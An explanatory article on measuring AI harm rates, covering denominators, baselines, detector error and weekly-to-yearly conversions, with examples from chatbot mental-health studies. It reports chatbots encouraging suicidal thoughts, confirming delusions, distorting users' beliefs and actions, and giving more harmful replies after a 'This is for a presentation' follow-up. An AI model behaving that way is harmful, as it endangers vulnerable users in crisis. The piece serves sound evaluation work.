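# Choosing denominators and baselines when judging whether AI harm rates are alarming

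## What a harm rate is, and why one set of events gives several

A harm rate is a count of harmful events divided by a measure of how much opportunity those events had to occur. Epidemiologists use such rates to follow disease, and road-safety researchers use them to compare crashes between roads or vehicles. Regulators, developers and journalists now want similar rates for AI systems in public use, such as chatbots, driverless cars and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The hard part is choosing what to divide by and what other rate to compare the result with, because either choice can make the same events look alarming or reassuring.

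### One chatbot, three verdicts

In this example, which uses made-up figures, a chatbot answers everyday questions, some of them about health. In one year, two million people have 60 million conversations with it, lasting three million hours in total, and 600 of its answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine. Nurses on a telephone advice line in the same country give 20 such answers that year. The line receives 400,000 calls from 200,000 people, lasting 100,000 hours in total.

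| Denominator (invented figures) | Chatbot, 600 events | Nurse line, 20 events | Chatbot's rate against the nurses' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the year | 30 per 100,000 | 10 per 100,000 | Three times as high |
| Conversations or calls | 1 per 100,000 | 5 per 100,000 | One fifth as high |
| Hours of conversation | 20 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | The same |

The verdicts differ because people use the two services differently. A chatbot user has 30 three-minute conversations a year, while a caller has two 15-minute conversations with the nurses. Events per user equal events per conversation multiplied by conversations per user, which gives 1 × 30 = 30 for the chatbot and 5 × 2 = 10 for the nurses. So the chatbot is safer per conversation but riskier per user over a year.

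Which rate matters depends on who is asking. The rate per conversation suits someone with a single question, while the rate per user suits a health ministry that expects people to use the chatbot regularly. The hourly rate is probably the least useful for this harm, since a nurse who talked more slowly would lower her rate while giving the same advice.

### The terms, using the same chatbot

The 600 dangerous answers are the numerator. The two million users, 60 million conversations and three million hours are three candidate denominators, each an attempt to measure exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". By that definition, most of the 60 million conversations do not belong in the denominator, because a request for a poem offers no opportunity for a dosing error.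 *Measures of Risk*, a training lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has the same rule for disease, so the denominator for a rate of ovarian cancer should exclude men. If four million of the chatbot's conversations and half of the nurses' calls concern medicines, the rates per 100,000 relevant conversations become 15 for the chatbot and 10 for the nurses. The chatbot, which looked five times safer per conversation, now looks 50% riskier.

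Incidence means new cases arising in a population over a stated period. If the 600 answers went to 600 different people, the incidence is 30 per 100,000 users in the year. Dividing by users counts each of them for the whole year, even though many people try a chatbot for a few weeks and leave. Person-time corrects for this by adding up how long each person was under observation. If the average user stayed for six months, two million users add up to one million person-years, and the incidence is 60 per 100,000 person-years. If the nurses' callers had access to the line all year, their rate stays at 10, and the gap widens from threefold to sixfold.

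The adjustment also matters in real data. *Measures of Risk* works through a study of 2,100 women in which 16 developed heart disease over four years and almost 1,400 dropped out. Dividing by the women enrolled gives 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year, while dividing by the 6,400 person-years observed gives 2.5 per 1,000 person-years. A weakness of person-time, also covered in the lesson, is that it counts ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten. That equivalence is doubtful for a harm that might build up over months of heavy use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

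Prevalence is the share of a population in a given state at a time or during a stated period, regardless of when they entered it. If each of the 600 people takes the wrong dose for a month, about 50 of roughly one million current users are doing so on any given day, a prevalence of 5 per 100,000. If each took it for a year instead, prevalence would be twelve times higher even though the chatbot had made no more errors. A survey of users would also count people who were already taking a dangerous dose before they first used the chatbot. Prevalence alone is therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot affected anyone.

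The nurses' rate is the baseline, the rate with which an analyst compares the chatbot's. The reference class is the group that supplies the baseline, here telephone nurses, though an analyst could have picked pharmacists or web searches. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same two million people without the chatbot, and it can differ a good deal from any reference class. Suppose 200,000 of them would have called the nurses, at 10 dangerous answers per 100,000, and the other 1.8 million would have guessed or searched the web, reaching a dangerous dose at a rate of 50 per 100,000. Then 920 people (20 + 900) would have been at risk without the chatbot, compared with 600 with it. The chatbot's rate per user is three times the nurses', but it is still an improvement on what its users would otherwise have done. This holds only if those who would have guessed or searched the web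 would have reached a dangerous dose at a rate above about 32 per 100,000, and an analyst can't get that rate from chatbot logs.

### What a raw count mixes together

People outside a company rarely have a denominator of any kind. They have a count of reports, from news stories, complaints or lawsuits, and that count is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

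Mengesha and colleagues break raw incident counts down in this way, as does *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Because only the number of reports is known and the other three numbers are not, the same change in reports can have very different causes. In the invented chatbot's first year, 60 million conversations at 1 dangerous answer per 100,000 produce 600 dangerous answers, and if people report one in ten, the public sees 60 reports. In the second year, use doubles to 120 million conversations, the developer halves the rate of dangerous answers to 0.5 per 100,000, and press attention raises reporting to one in five. The chatbot again gives 600 dangerous answers, but the public sees 120 reports, twice as many as before, even though the chatbot is now twice as safe per conversation. The public would also see 120 reports if use and reporting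 had stayed the same and the rate of dangerous answers had doubled.

The reporting share can shift a lot with small changes at each step between a harm and its entry in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps: somebody must detect the harm, recognise the AI system's part in it, record it and disclose it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it within scope. If half of the cases pass each step, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, so the count triples with no change in harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies mostly on news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index. We cannot tell from those two totals alone which of the three quantities grew.

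Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the quantities for one serious harm. They estimated the number of US conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Nobody publishes that number, so they calculated it from three others. They first estimated weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied this by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI. Then they applied the share of poor replies they inferred from OpenAI's tests of its own models: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

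By these estimates, the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while the harmful ones rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell by nearly half, from 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 to 12. An observer could report a large rise, a smaller rise or a fall, depending on which measure they chose.

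The fall is uncertain because it comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations. The researchers applied those results to every other company's chatbot, so if rival products improved more slowly, the true fall is smaller. They rate their confidence as medium. When they simulated rough margins of error, the rate fell as use rose in 59% of runs, the rate rose in 10%, and the rest could not be classified.

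A falling rate also does not mean that the harm is small or shrinking. By this estimate, there were still 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, makes a similar point about the most advanced AI systems in general. It found that usage was growing substantially faster than incidents, but cautioned that the declining ratio of incidents to usage does not show the absolute level of risk.

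### Santoro's denominator problem

In his essay *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026), a management professor who advised a project on classifying AI incidents, argues that people working in AI governance count harms without measuring the opportunities for harm, and then draw conclusions the data cannot support. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy. Santoro exempts driverless cars, whose operators log their miles, but finds the denominator missing nearly everywhere else. In hiring, he cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers need not disclose its role and vendors do not report volumes.

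Medicine is Santoro's hardest case. Hospitals already record adverse events, but no major regulator has a method for turning those counts into rates, and it is not obvious what the denominator should be. Santoro offers three candidates, which can give very different rates. In a hypothetical hospital, for example, 30 patients come to harm in a year after care that involved AI.

| Candidate denominator | Invented volume in the year | Harm rate |
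|---|---|---|
| Each output of the AI system, whether or not a clinician sees it | 2,000,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 |
| Each AI-assisted decision, where the system recommends and a clinician responds | 40,000 | 75 per 100,000 |
| Each patient encounter in which an AI system is active | 10,000 | 300 per 100,000 |

Counting outputs captures everything the software does, but one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of them, mostly in the background, and current records do not let anyone trace a patient's injury to a particular one. Outputs are also the easiest denominator to inflate. A vendor could halve its harm rate by doubling the number of outputs with risk scores that nobody reads. Encounters are the simplest to approximate from existing data, but counting them lumps together a visit where the AI played a trivial part and one where it drove the diagnosis. AI-assisted decisions look like the best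 of the three, since they are the points where the software can change someone's care. Most electronic health records do not flag them today, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. He adds that the choice of denominator implies a view of where responsibility lies. That seems right, because a rate per output directs attention to the model, while a rate per decision directs it to the clinician and the tool together.

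Even a perfectly logged rate would not show what caused the harm, as he acknowledges. Hospital patients are already ill, and some of the 30 would have come to harm under unassisted care, so the hospital needs a controlled comparison as well as a denominator.

His claim that a numerator without a denominator is "uninterpretable" goes a little too far. A verified count proves that a harm can happen and gives a minimum for the total, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases. A single death may be reason enough to investigate a product. But the count alone cannot show whether the product is getting more dangerous or is worse than the alternative.

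### The order of the work

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe a recurring mistake in which analysts start with whatever data they have and then look for a claim to attach to it. They recommend naming the claim or decision first, then working out what evidence it needs. They treat exposure as part of the claim rather than a correction to make later.

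For the dosing chatbot, the decision might be whether a health ministry should send the nurses' callers to it. The analyst first defines the event, including whether a dose too low to work counts as dangerous, and checks how many dangerous answers the detection method misses and how many safe ones it flags. The analyst then chooses the unit of exposure, which could be users, conversations or messages over a week or a year, or hours, tasks or relevant opportunities. The next choice is the comparison, which could be nurses, an earlier version of the chatbot or the callers' own guesses. Once there is a rate and a baseline, the analyst tests whether the difference could be due to chance, patchy reporting, a small number of cases or a different mix of users. The response is decided last, because a rate three times the nurses' might justify a warning, a redesign or no action, depending on where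 those callers would otherwise get advice.

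## Defining the harmful event and checking how it is detected

Reports about chatbots and mental health often treat four different events as one harm: a user tells the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replies badly, the reply changes what the user believes or intends, and the user comes to physical harm. Each event needs its own evidence and supports a different claim.

| Event | Evidence needed | Claim it supports |
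|---|---|---|
| A user discloses distress | Conversation logs | People in distress use the chatbot |
| The chatbot replies badly | Expert grading of its replies | The chatbot handles some of these conversations poorly |
| The reply influences the user | A comparison of similar users who received different replies | The chatbot changes what people believe or do |
| The user is injured | Medical or coroners' records, with evidence about the cause | The chatbot contributes to injuries |

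OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent. This figure belongs in the first row. A telephone crisis line would have a far higher disclosure rate, and nobody would consider that a fault.

Failing to offer crisis resources doesn't reliably lead to harm, and a response that offers them can still be harmful. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They counted a failure when clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-harm content and the user received no crisis resources. They found three failures, all involving self-harm, and in one of them the user wrote afterwards that the urge to cut had gone away. Axios (2026), in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide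 risk*, reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that a model may urge a user to seek support while also supplying the suicide-themed story or practical help with preparing for death that the user asked for. A rule that only checks for a hotline number would pass such a response, even though it would count the three Ash conversations as failures.

Incident databases can mix all four events. Of the 12 matching entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database for 2025, six concern individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three concern safety tests, and three are general stories, including one based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many harms lay behind each entry. The estimates totalled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.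 Almost all of the increase came from OpenAI's statement and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas, so the total counts disclosures and product designs together with deaths. A second database, run by the OECD, had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

### Turning a headline into a question

Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, which requires analysts to state what they are counting. The letters stand for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. The question then takes the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?"

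In the researchers' own self-harm study, the subjects are US conversations with chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support, the risk event is a harmful reply, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An analyst who wanted to count deaths would have to write a different question, with people as the subjects. The researchers also suggest revising a question that is too narrow, such as when a search for suicides among teenagers mostly turns up adults and attempted suicides.

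The template helps readers interpret headlines such as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The study appeared in BMJ Open, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes its method.

| Part of the question | What the study counted | What the headline suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 250 answers from five chatbots | The answers chatbots give the public |
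| Opportunity | Questions on five subjects prone to misinformation, written to "strain" the chatbots | Any medical question |
| Risk event | An answer that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm | A "poor" answer |
| Timeframe | A test in February 2025 | The present |

The study rated 50% of the answers in its test as problematic (30% "somewhat" and 20% "highly"), but it does not answer the question the headline suggests. Even within the test, the figure depended on the mix of questions, since open-ended ones produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial approach may have overstated how common problems are. CIDRAP repeats this caveat, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) told readers that the study was designed as a real-world test.

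### Why most flags can be wrong

A company with hundreds of millions of users can't have clinicians read every conversation, so it relies on software to flag the worrying ones. The software's accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. When the event is rare, most of the flagged conversations can be false positives even if both numbers are high.

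Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of one million users (0.05%) are true cases, and that the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 400 of the true cases, along with 0.1% of the other 999,500 users, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. In total it flags about 1,400 users, or 0.14%, and only 29% of the flags are correct. Reporting 0.14% as the prevalence would overstate the true rate almost threefold.

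If the analyst knows the detector's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true figure:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed cases. Here the formula gives (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 ÷ 0.799, or 0.05%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and for rare events specificity matters most. If the detector flags 0.14% of users but its specificity is 99.95%, the true prevalence is 0.11%, more than double the first estimate. If specificity is 99.86%, false alarms could account for every flag. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate less. If sensitivity is 60% instead of 80%, the first estimate rises only to 0.07%.

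False alarms also make trends look smaller than they are. If the true prevalence in this example doubled to 0.1%, the flagged share would rise by less than a third, from 0.14% to 0.18%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its 2025 figures: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall means sensitivity. The footnote compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But OpenAI doesn't give its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected its estimates for false positives, so outsiders can't apply the formula to those estimates. None of the large AI laboratories appears to have published these error rates for its live traffic.

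The researchers who audited Ash, several of whom work for its maker, Slingshot AI, compared their detector's results with clinicians' judgement. The detector is a language model that labels conversations. The clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its labels and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The detector had flagged all six and five of the other 594, so its measured sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was 99.2%, and 6 of its 11 flags were correct.

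Even so, six cases are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely, and it could be as low as 54% on the researchers' 95% confidence interval. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from December 2025, the detector flagged 224, or 2.24%. The formula corrects this to a true prevalence of 1.4%, but the interval for specificity, 98.1% to 99.7%, is wide enough on its own that the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.9%.

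The share of a filter's flags that are correct depends on how common the event is, so it doesn't carry over from a laboratory test set to real use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a crisis filter had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide, and that 87.5% of its flags were correct. The error counts imply that about 14% of the test examples concerned suicide. If the share in real use were 0.05%, about 2% of the same filter's flags would be correct.

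### Failure rates on hard tests and in ordinary use

Test difficulty matters just as much when researchers grade a chatbot's replies. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it chose because they were likely to draw bad replies. It wanted a test its models would still sometimes fail, so that it could measure improvement. The table shows its October 2025 scores, converted to failure rates, beside its estimates of the improvement in live traffic.

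| Topic | Failures on the hard test, previous GPT-5 | Failures on the hard test, October GPT-5 | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It published only relative reductions for live traffic, so a 65% reduction could mean a drop from 30% to about 10% or from 0.3% to about 0.1%. The grading is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

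Mengesha and colleagues used these hard-test failure rates to estimate that there were 4 million harmful conversations in 2025. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary use, the estimate would be 400,000. Their finding that the failure rate fell is better supported, since OpenAI's estimates for live traffic also point to a large improvement.

A model's failure rate can depend as much on the test prompts as on the model. Stamatis and colleagues ran the same models on several published test sets, without the safeguards used in finished products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to 29% of one set of prompts on suicide and self-harm, but responded appropriately almost every time in two other tests on the same subjects. Another model, Ash, gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the first set, but its rate rose to 10% when the testers followed up with "This is for a presentation".

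Some tests include easy prompts for comparison. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make to ChatGPT and matched each with a control statement of similar length and style. In one pair, described by The Washington Times (2026), a woman suspects a clone has replaced her husband; in the control, she wants to confront him about a possible affair. The researchers gave all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025, and clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts.

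This design shows that psychotic content makes ChatGPT's replies worse, but not how often ChatGPT gives bad replies in ordinary use, because the researchers made half of the prompts psychotic. It also counts replies, so it doesn't measure whether anyone became more delusional.

The press made the result sound more dramatic than it was. For the free version, the study reports odds ratios of about 26 and 43 from two different analyses. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, treated the first as a ratio of probabilities, and The Washington Times did the same with the second. The study's abstract uses similar wording. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of control prompts drew a less appropriate reply, a rate 26 times as high would be 130%, which is impossible. An odds ratio of 26 would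 imply a rate of 58% for psychotic prompts, about 12 times as high.

An analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, led to an even larger leap from a test to ordinary use. For the New York Times, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA consists of tricky questions that at least one AI model had failed in an earlier screening. Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers, which could add errors.

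Several outlets applied the 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* estimated tens of millions of possibly wrong answers an hour, and Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated about 225 billion a year. The OECD's incident monitor, in *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026), said the errors occurred in "about 9-15% of search results". Google objected that the test did not reflect what people search for. Google has an interest in saying so, but it is right on this point. The test is better evidence that the summaries improved on these questions than of how often they mislead the public.

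A test that uses hard prompts can still understate the risk. Amandeep Jutla, who worked on the psychotic-prompt study, told Dolan that it may do this because it tested single messages, and chatbots tend to do worse in long conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, tested longer exchanges, using 2,160 scenarios based on 18 documented cases of serious harm. An AI model rated 37% of the replies it classified as making the situation worse. But the scenarios all involved an escalating crisis, so the 37%, like the single-prompt results, is not a rate for ordinary users. The model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it may have misread some of them.

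Transluce came closer to real use by simulating more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users behave more like real ones. That should make the failures more realistic, but the simulations do not measure how often real users encounter them.

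That requires sampling real conversations, as the Ash researchers did. They found three failures in 20,000 conversations. This rate comes from real use, but it covers only users who agreed to share their data and only cases that the detector flagged. To check for missed cases, the researchers relied on the 600 conversations that clinicians read. Those contained no failures, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 100 conversations in 20,000.

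## Counting per user, per conversation or per message, and per week or per year

Sampling real conversations, as the Ash researchers did, gives a rate per conversation. Most readers want to know how many people have such conversations, and over what period. Working that out requires data AI companies rarely publish, chiefly how often the same people appear more than once.

### OpenAI's figures for users and messages

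In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week, and the share of messages that contain such signs. The last column of the table applies the user shares to 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
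| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the last column would overstate the total, because some users show more than one kind of sign. The number who show at least one could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to almost 3 million, if they don't overlap. The subheading of Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Those two groups together contain between 1.2 million and 2.4 million people, before any correction for false positives.

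Where a user share and a message share cover the same signs, an analyst can combine them to estimate how many worrying messages a flagged user sends:

flagged messages per flagged user = (message share ÷ user share) × messages per average user

Suppose the average user sends 30 messages a week. For psychosis or mania, the formula gives (0.01 ÷ 0.07) × 30, or about four flagged messages per flagged user. For emotional attachment, it gives six. These answers are rough because OpenAI rounds its shares to two decimal places. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the estimate of four could be as low as two or as high as seven.

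For suicide, the same calculation gives ten messages, but that number is meaningless because the two percentages measure different things. The 0.15% covers only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% also covers messages with implicit signs and messages about suicidal thoughts without a plan. Many of those messages may come from users outside the 0.15%. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly says that 0.05% of messages have "those same indicators" as the 0.15% of users.

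OpenAI did not publish the share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts, and the message figure gives only a loose upper limit on it. At 30 messages per user per week, 0.05% of messages is 15 flagged messages per 1,000 users. If each came from a different person, 1.5% of users would show such signs in a week, ten times the published 0.15%.

OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, but it does not appear to have published any. The number of ChatGPT users has since grown, to more than one billion a week according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Multiplying one billion by 0.15% gives 1.5 million people, but this assumes that the share stayed the same for a year while the user base changed.

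OpenAI's newer numbers instead count referrals to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that count. Dividing it by a billion weekly users would not give a sound rate, because the referrals cover three months and more people use ChatGPT over three months than in any one week. The count also depends on when OpenAI decides to involve the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report may include better figures.

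### Anthropic's figures for conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, counted conversations instead of users. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a chatbot leads people to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

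A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but it could still have rated some moderate cases as severe, or the reverse.

The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, even if it didn't. The researchers compare this potential with the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands an illness. That power creates the potential for harm even when the doctor uses it well.

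A conversation has severe potential for distorted beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion. For value judgements and actions, the severe level depends mostly on whether the user systematically hands moral judgements to Claude or lets it make decisions in many areas of life. The severe rate for value judgements or actions could therefore rise because users changed, even if Claude did not.

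Anthropic published these rates in its summary of the study, and the mild and moderate ones are approximate readings from a chart.

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The ranking of problems by frequency depends on the severity threshold. Distorted actions are the rarest problem at the severe level and the most common at the other two. Headlines about "severe" cases and "moderate or severe" cases would therefore name different problems as the most common, even though both used the same week of data.

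The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. They treat these figures as minimums, because a person who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

The denominator for these figures should include both moderate and severe conversations, because the researchers checked both. On that basis, signs of real distortion appeared in about 10% of the conversations that put beliefs at risk and about 2% of those that put actions at risk. Dividing by the severe rates alone would imply that, for actions, more than 100% of severe cases had become real.

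The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. Software development made up about 40% of conversations and had a rate below 1%. The overall rates therefore reflect what people use Claude for as well as how it behaves. The same chatbot would have much higher rates if people used it mainly for relationship advice, and Sharma and colleagues expect large differences between companies.

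### Why the rising trend is hard to interpret

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of real distortion also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

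The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared as soon as people began using them. Personal topics also became more common among the rated conversations, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the rate rose within those topics too.

The denominator here is the number of conversations that users chose to rate, and their reasons for rating can change. Anthropic suggests that as its models improve, users may send fewer complaints about basic mistakes. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 30 with disempowering potential, and users then stop rating 370 of the other 970 because better models give them less to complain about. The share rises from 3% to 4.8%, although the number with disempowering potential is still 30. Users may also have become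 more willing to talk to Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations, so the trend is a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence that Claude has become more harmful.

User ratings are a poor warning signal. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs also rated their conversations favourably, so a company that waited for complaints would miss many of these cases.

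### From conversations to people

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. They can't say how many people would have them, because they analysed each conversation separately. It could be 76,000 people with one such conversation each, or a much smaller group with several each.

Suppose 100,000 people each have ten conversations a week, which makes one million conversations. At 1 in 1,300, about 770 of them are severe. If these conversations occur independently, a user's severe conversation one day makes another no more likely the next. The share of users who have at least one in a week is then:

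1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^10 = 0.77%

At the other extreme, all ten conversations are severe for some users and none are for everyone else. The 770 conversations then come from only 77 people, or 0.077% of users. One formula covers both extremes and everything between them:

share of users affected = (conversations per user × rate per conversation) ÷ severe conversations per affected user

| Severe conversations per affected user, in a week | People affected, of 100,000 | Share of users |
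|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770 | 0.77% |
| 3 | 257 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 77 | 0.077% |

A company can easily count conversations per user, and the study gives the rate per conversation. Neither figure shows how much severe conversations cluster among the same people, and in this example that clustering can change the estimated share of users affected tenfold. The range is wider still if some people use the chatbot much more than others. If each affected user had 50 severe conversations a week, the 770 would come from about 15 people, or 0.015% of users.

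Some clustering seems very likely. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that a small group of heavy users accounts for most emotionally charged conversations with the chatbot. Its researchers caution that effects on such a small group may not show up in averages across all users. Anthropic also found that its cases most often involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal decisions. Some users kept "memory files" to continue a romantic relationship with Claude across conversations.

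This evidence suggests that 0.77% is too high, but not by how much. An emotionally charged conversation isn't necessarily disempowering, and neither study reports how many severe conversations an affected user has.

Harm can be worse even when it affects a smaller share of users. If 770 people each have one conversation in which Claude confirms a false belief, many of them may forget it or hear otherwise from a friend. If 77 people hear the same confirmation in every conversation, they are probably in much more danger. Sharma and colleagues argue that distortions compound, because people who act on false beliefs can end up in situations shaped by them. An analyst should therefore report both the number of affected users and how often they have such conversations.

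The conversion also changes with how often people use the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If the average rose from 10 to 15 conversations a week, the independent estimate would rise from 0.77% to about 1.15% of users, even though each conversation was as safe as before.

### From weeks to years

The same difficulty arises when converting a weekly rate to a yearly one. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week. If the same people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, the share over a year is also 0.15%. If each week is independent, the yearly share is:

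1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52 = 7.5%

If 0.15% of 800 million users show signs each week, the yearly total is 1.2 million people when they are the same users every week and about 60 million when they are different users each week. For cases in between, an analyst can estimate the yearly share of users by multiplying 0.15% by 52 weeks, which gives 7.8%, and dividing by the average number of weeks in which a flagged user shows signs.

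| Weeks with signs, per flagged user | Share of users over the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 12 | 0.65% |
| 52 | 0.15% |

The top row is slightly above 7.5% because it is calculated as if nobody shows signs twice, whereas a few people would do so by chance if weeks were independent.

Neither extreme is realistic. A suicidal crisis can last for weeks or return months later, so the weeks are not independent, but few people would show explicit signs in all 52. The calculation also assumes that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year. If 1.6 billion people used it at some point in the year, and the same 1.2 million showed signs every week, the yearly share would be 0.075%.

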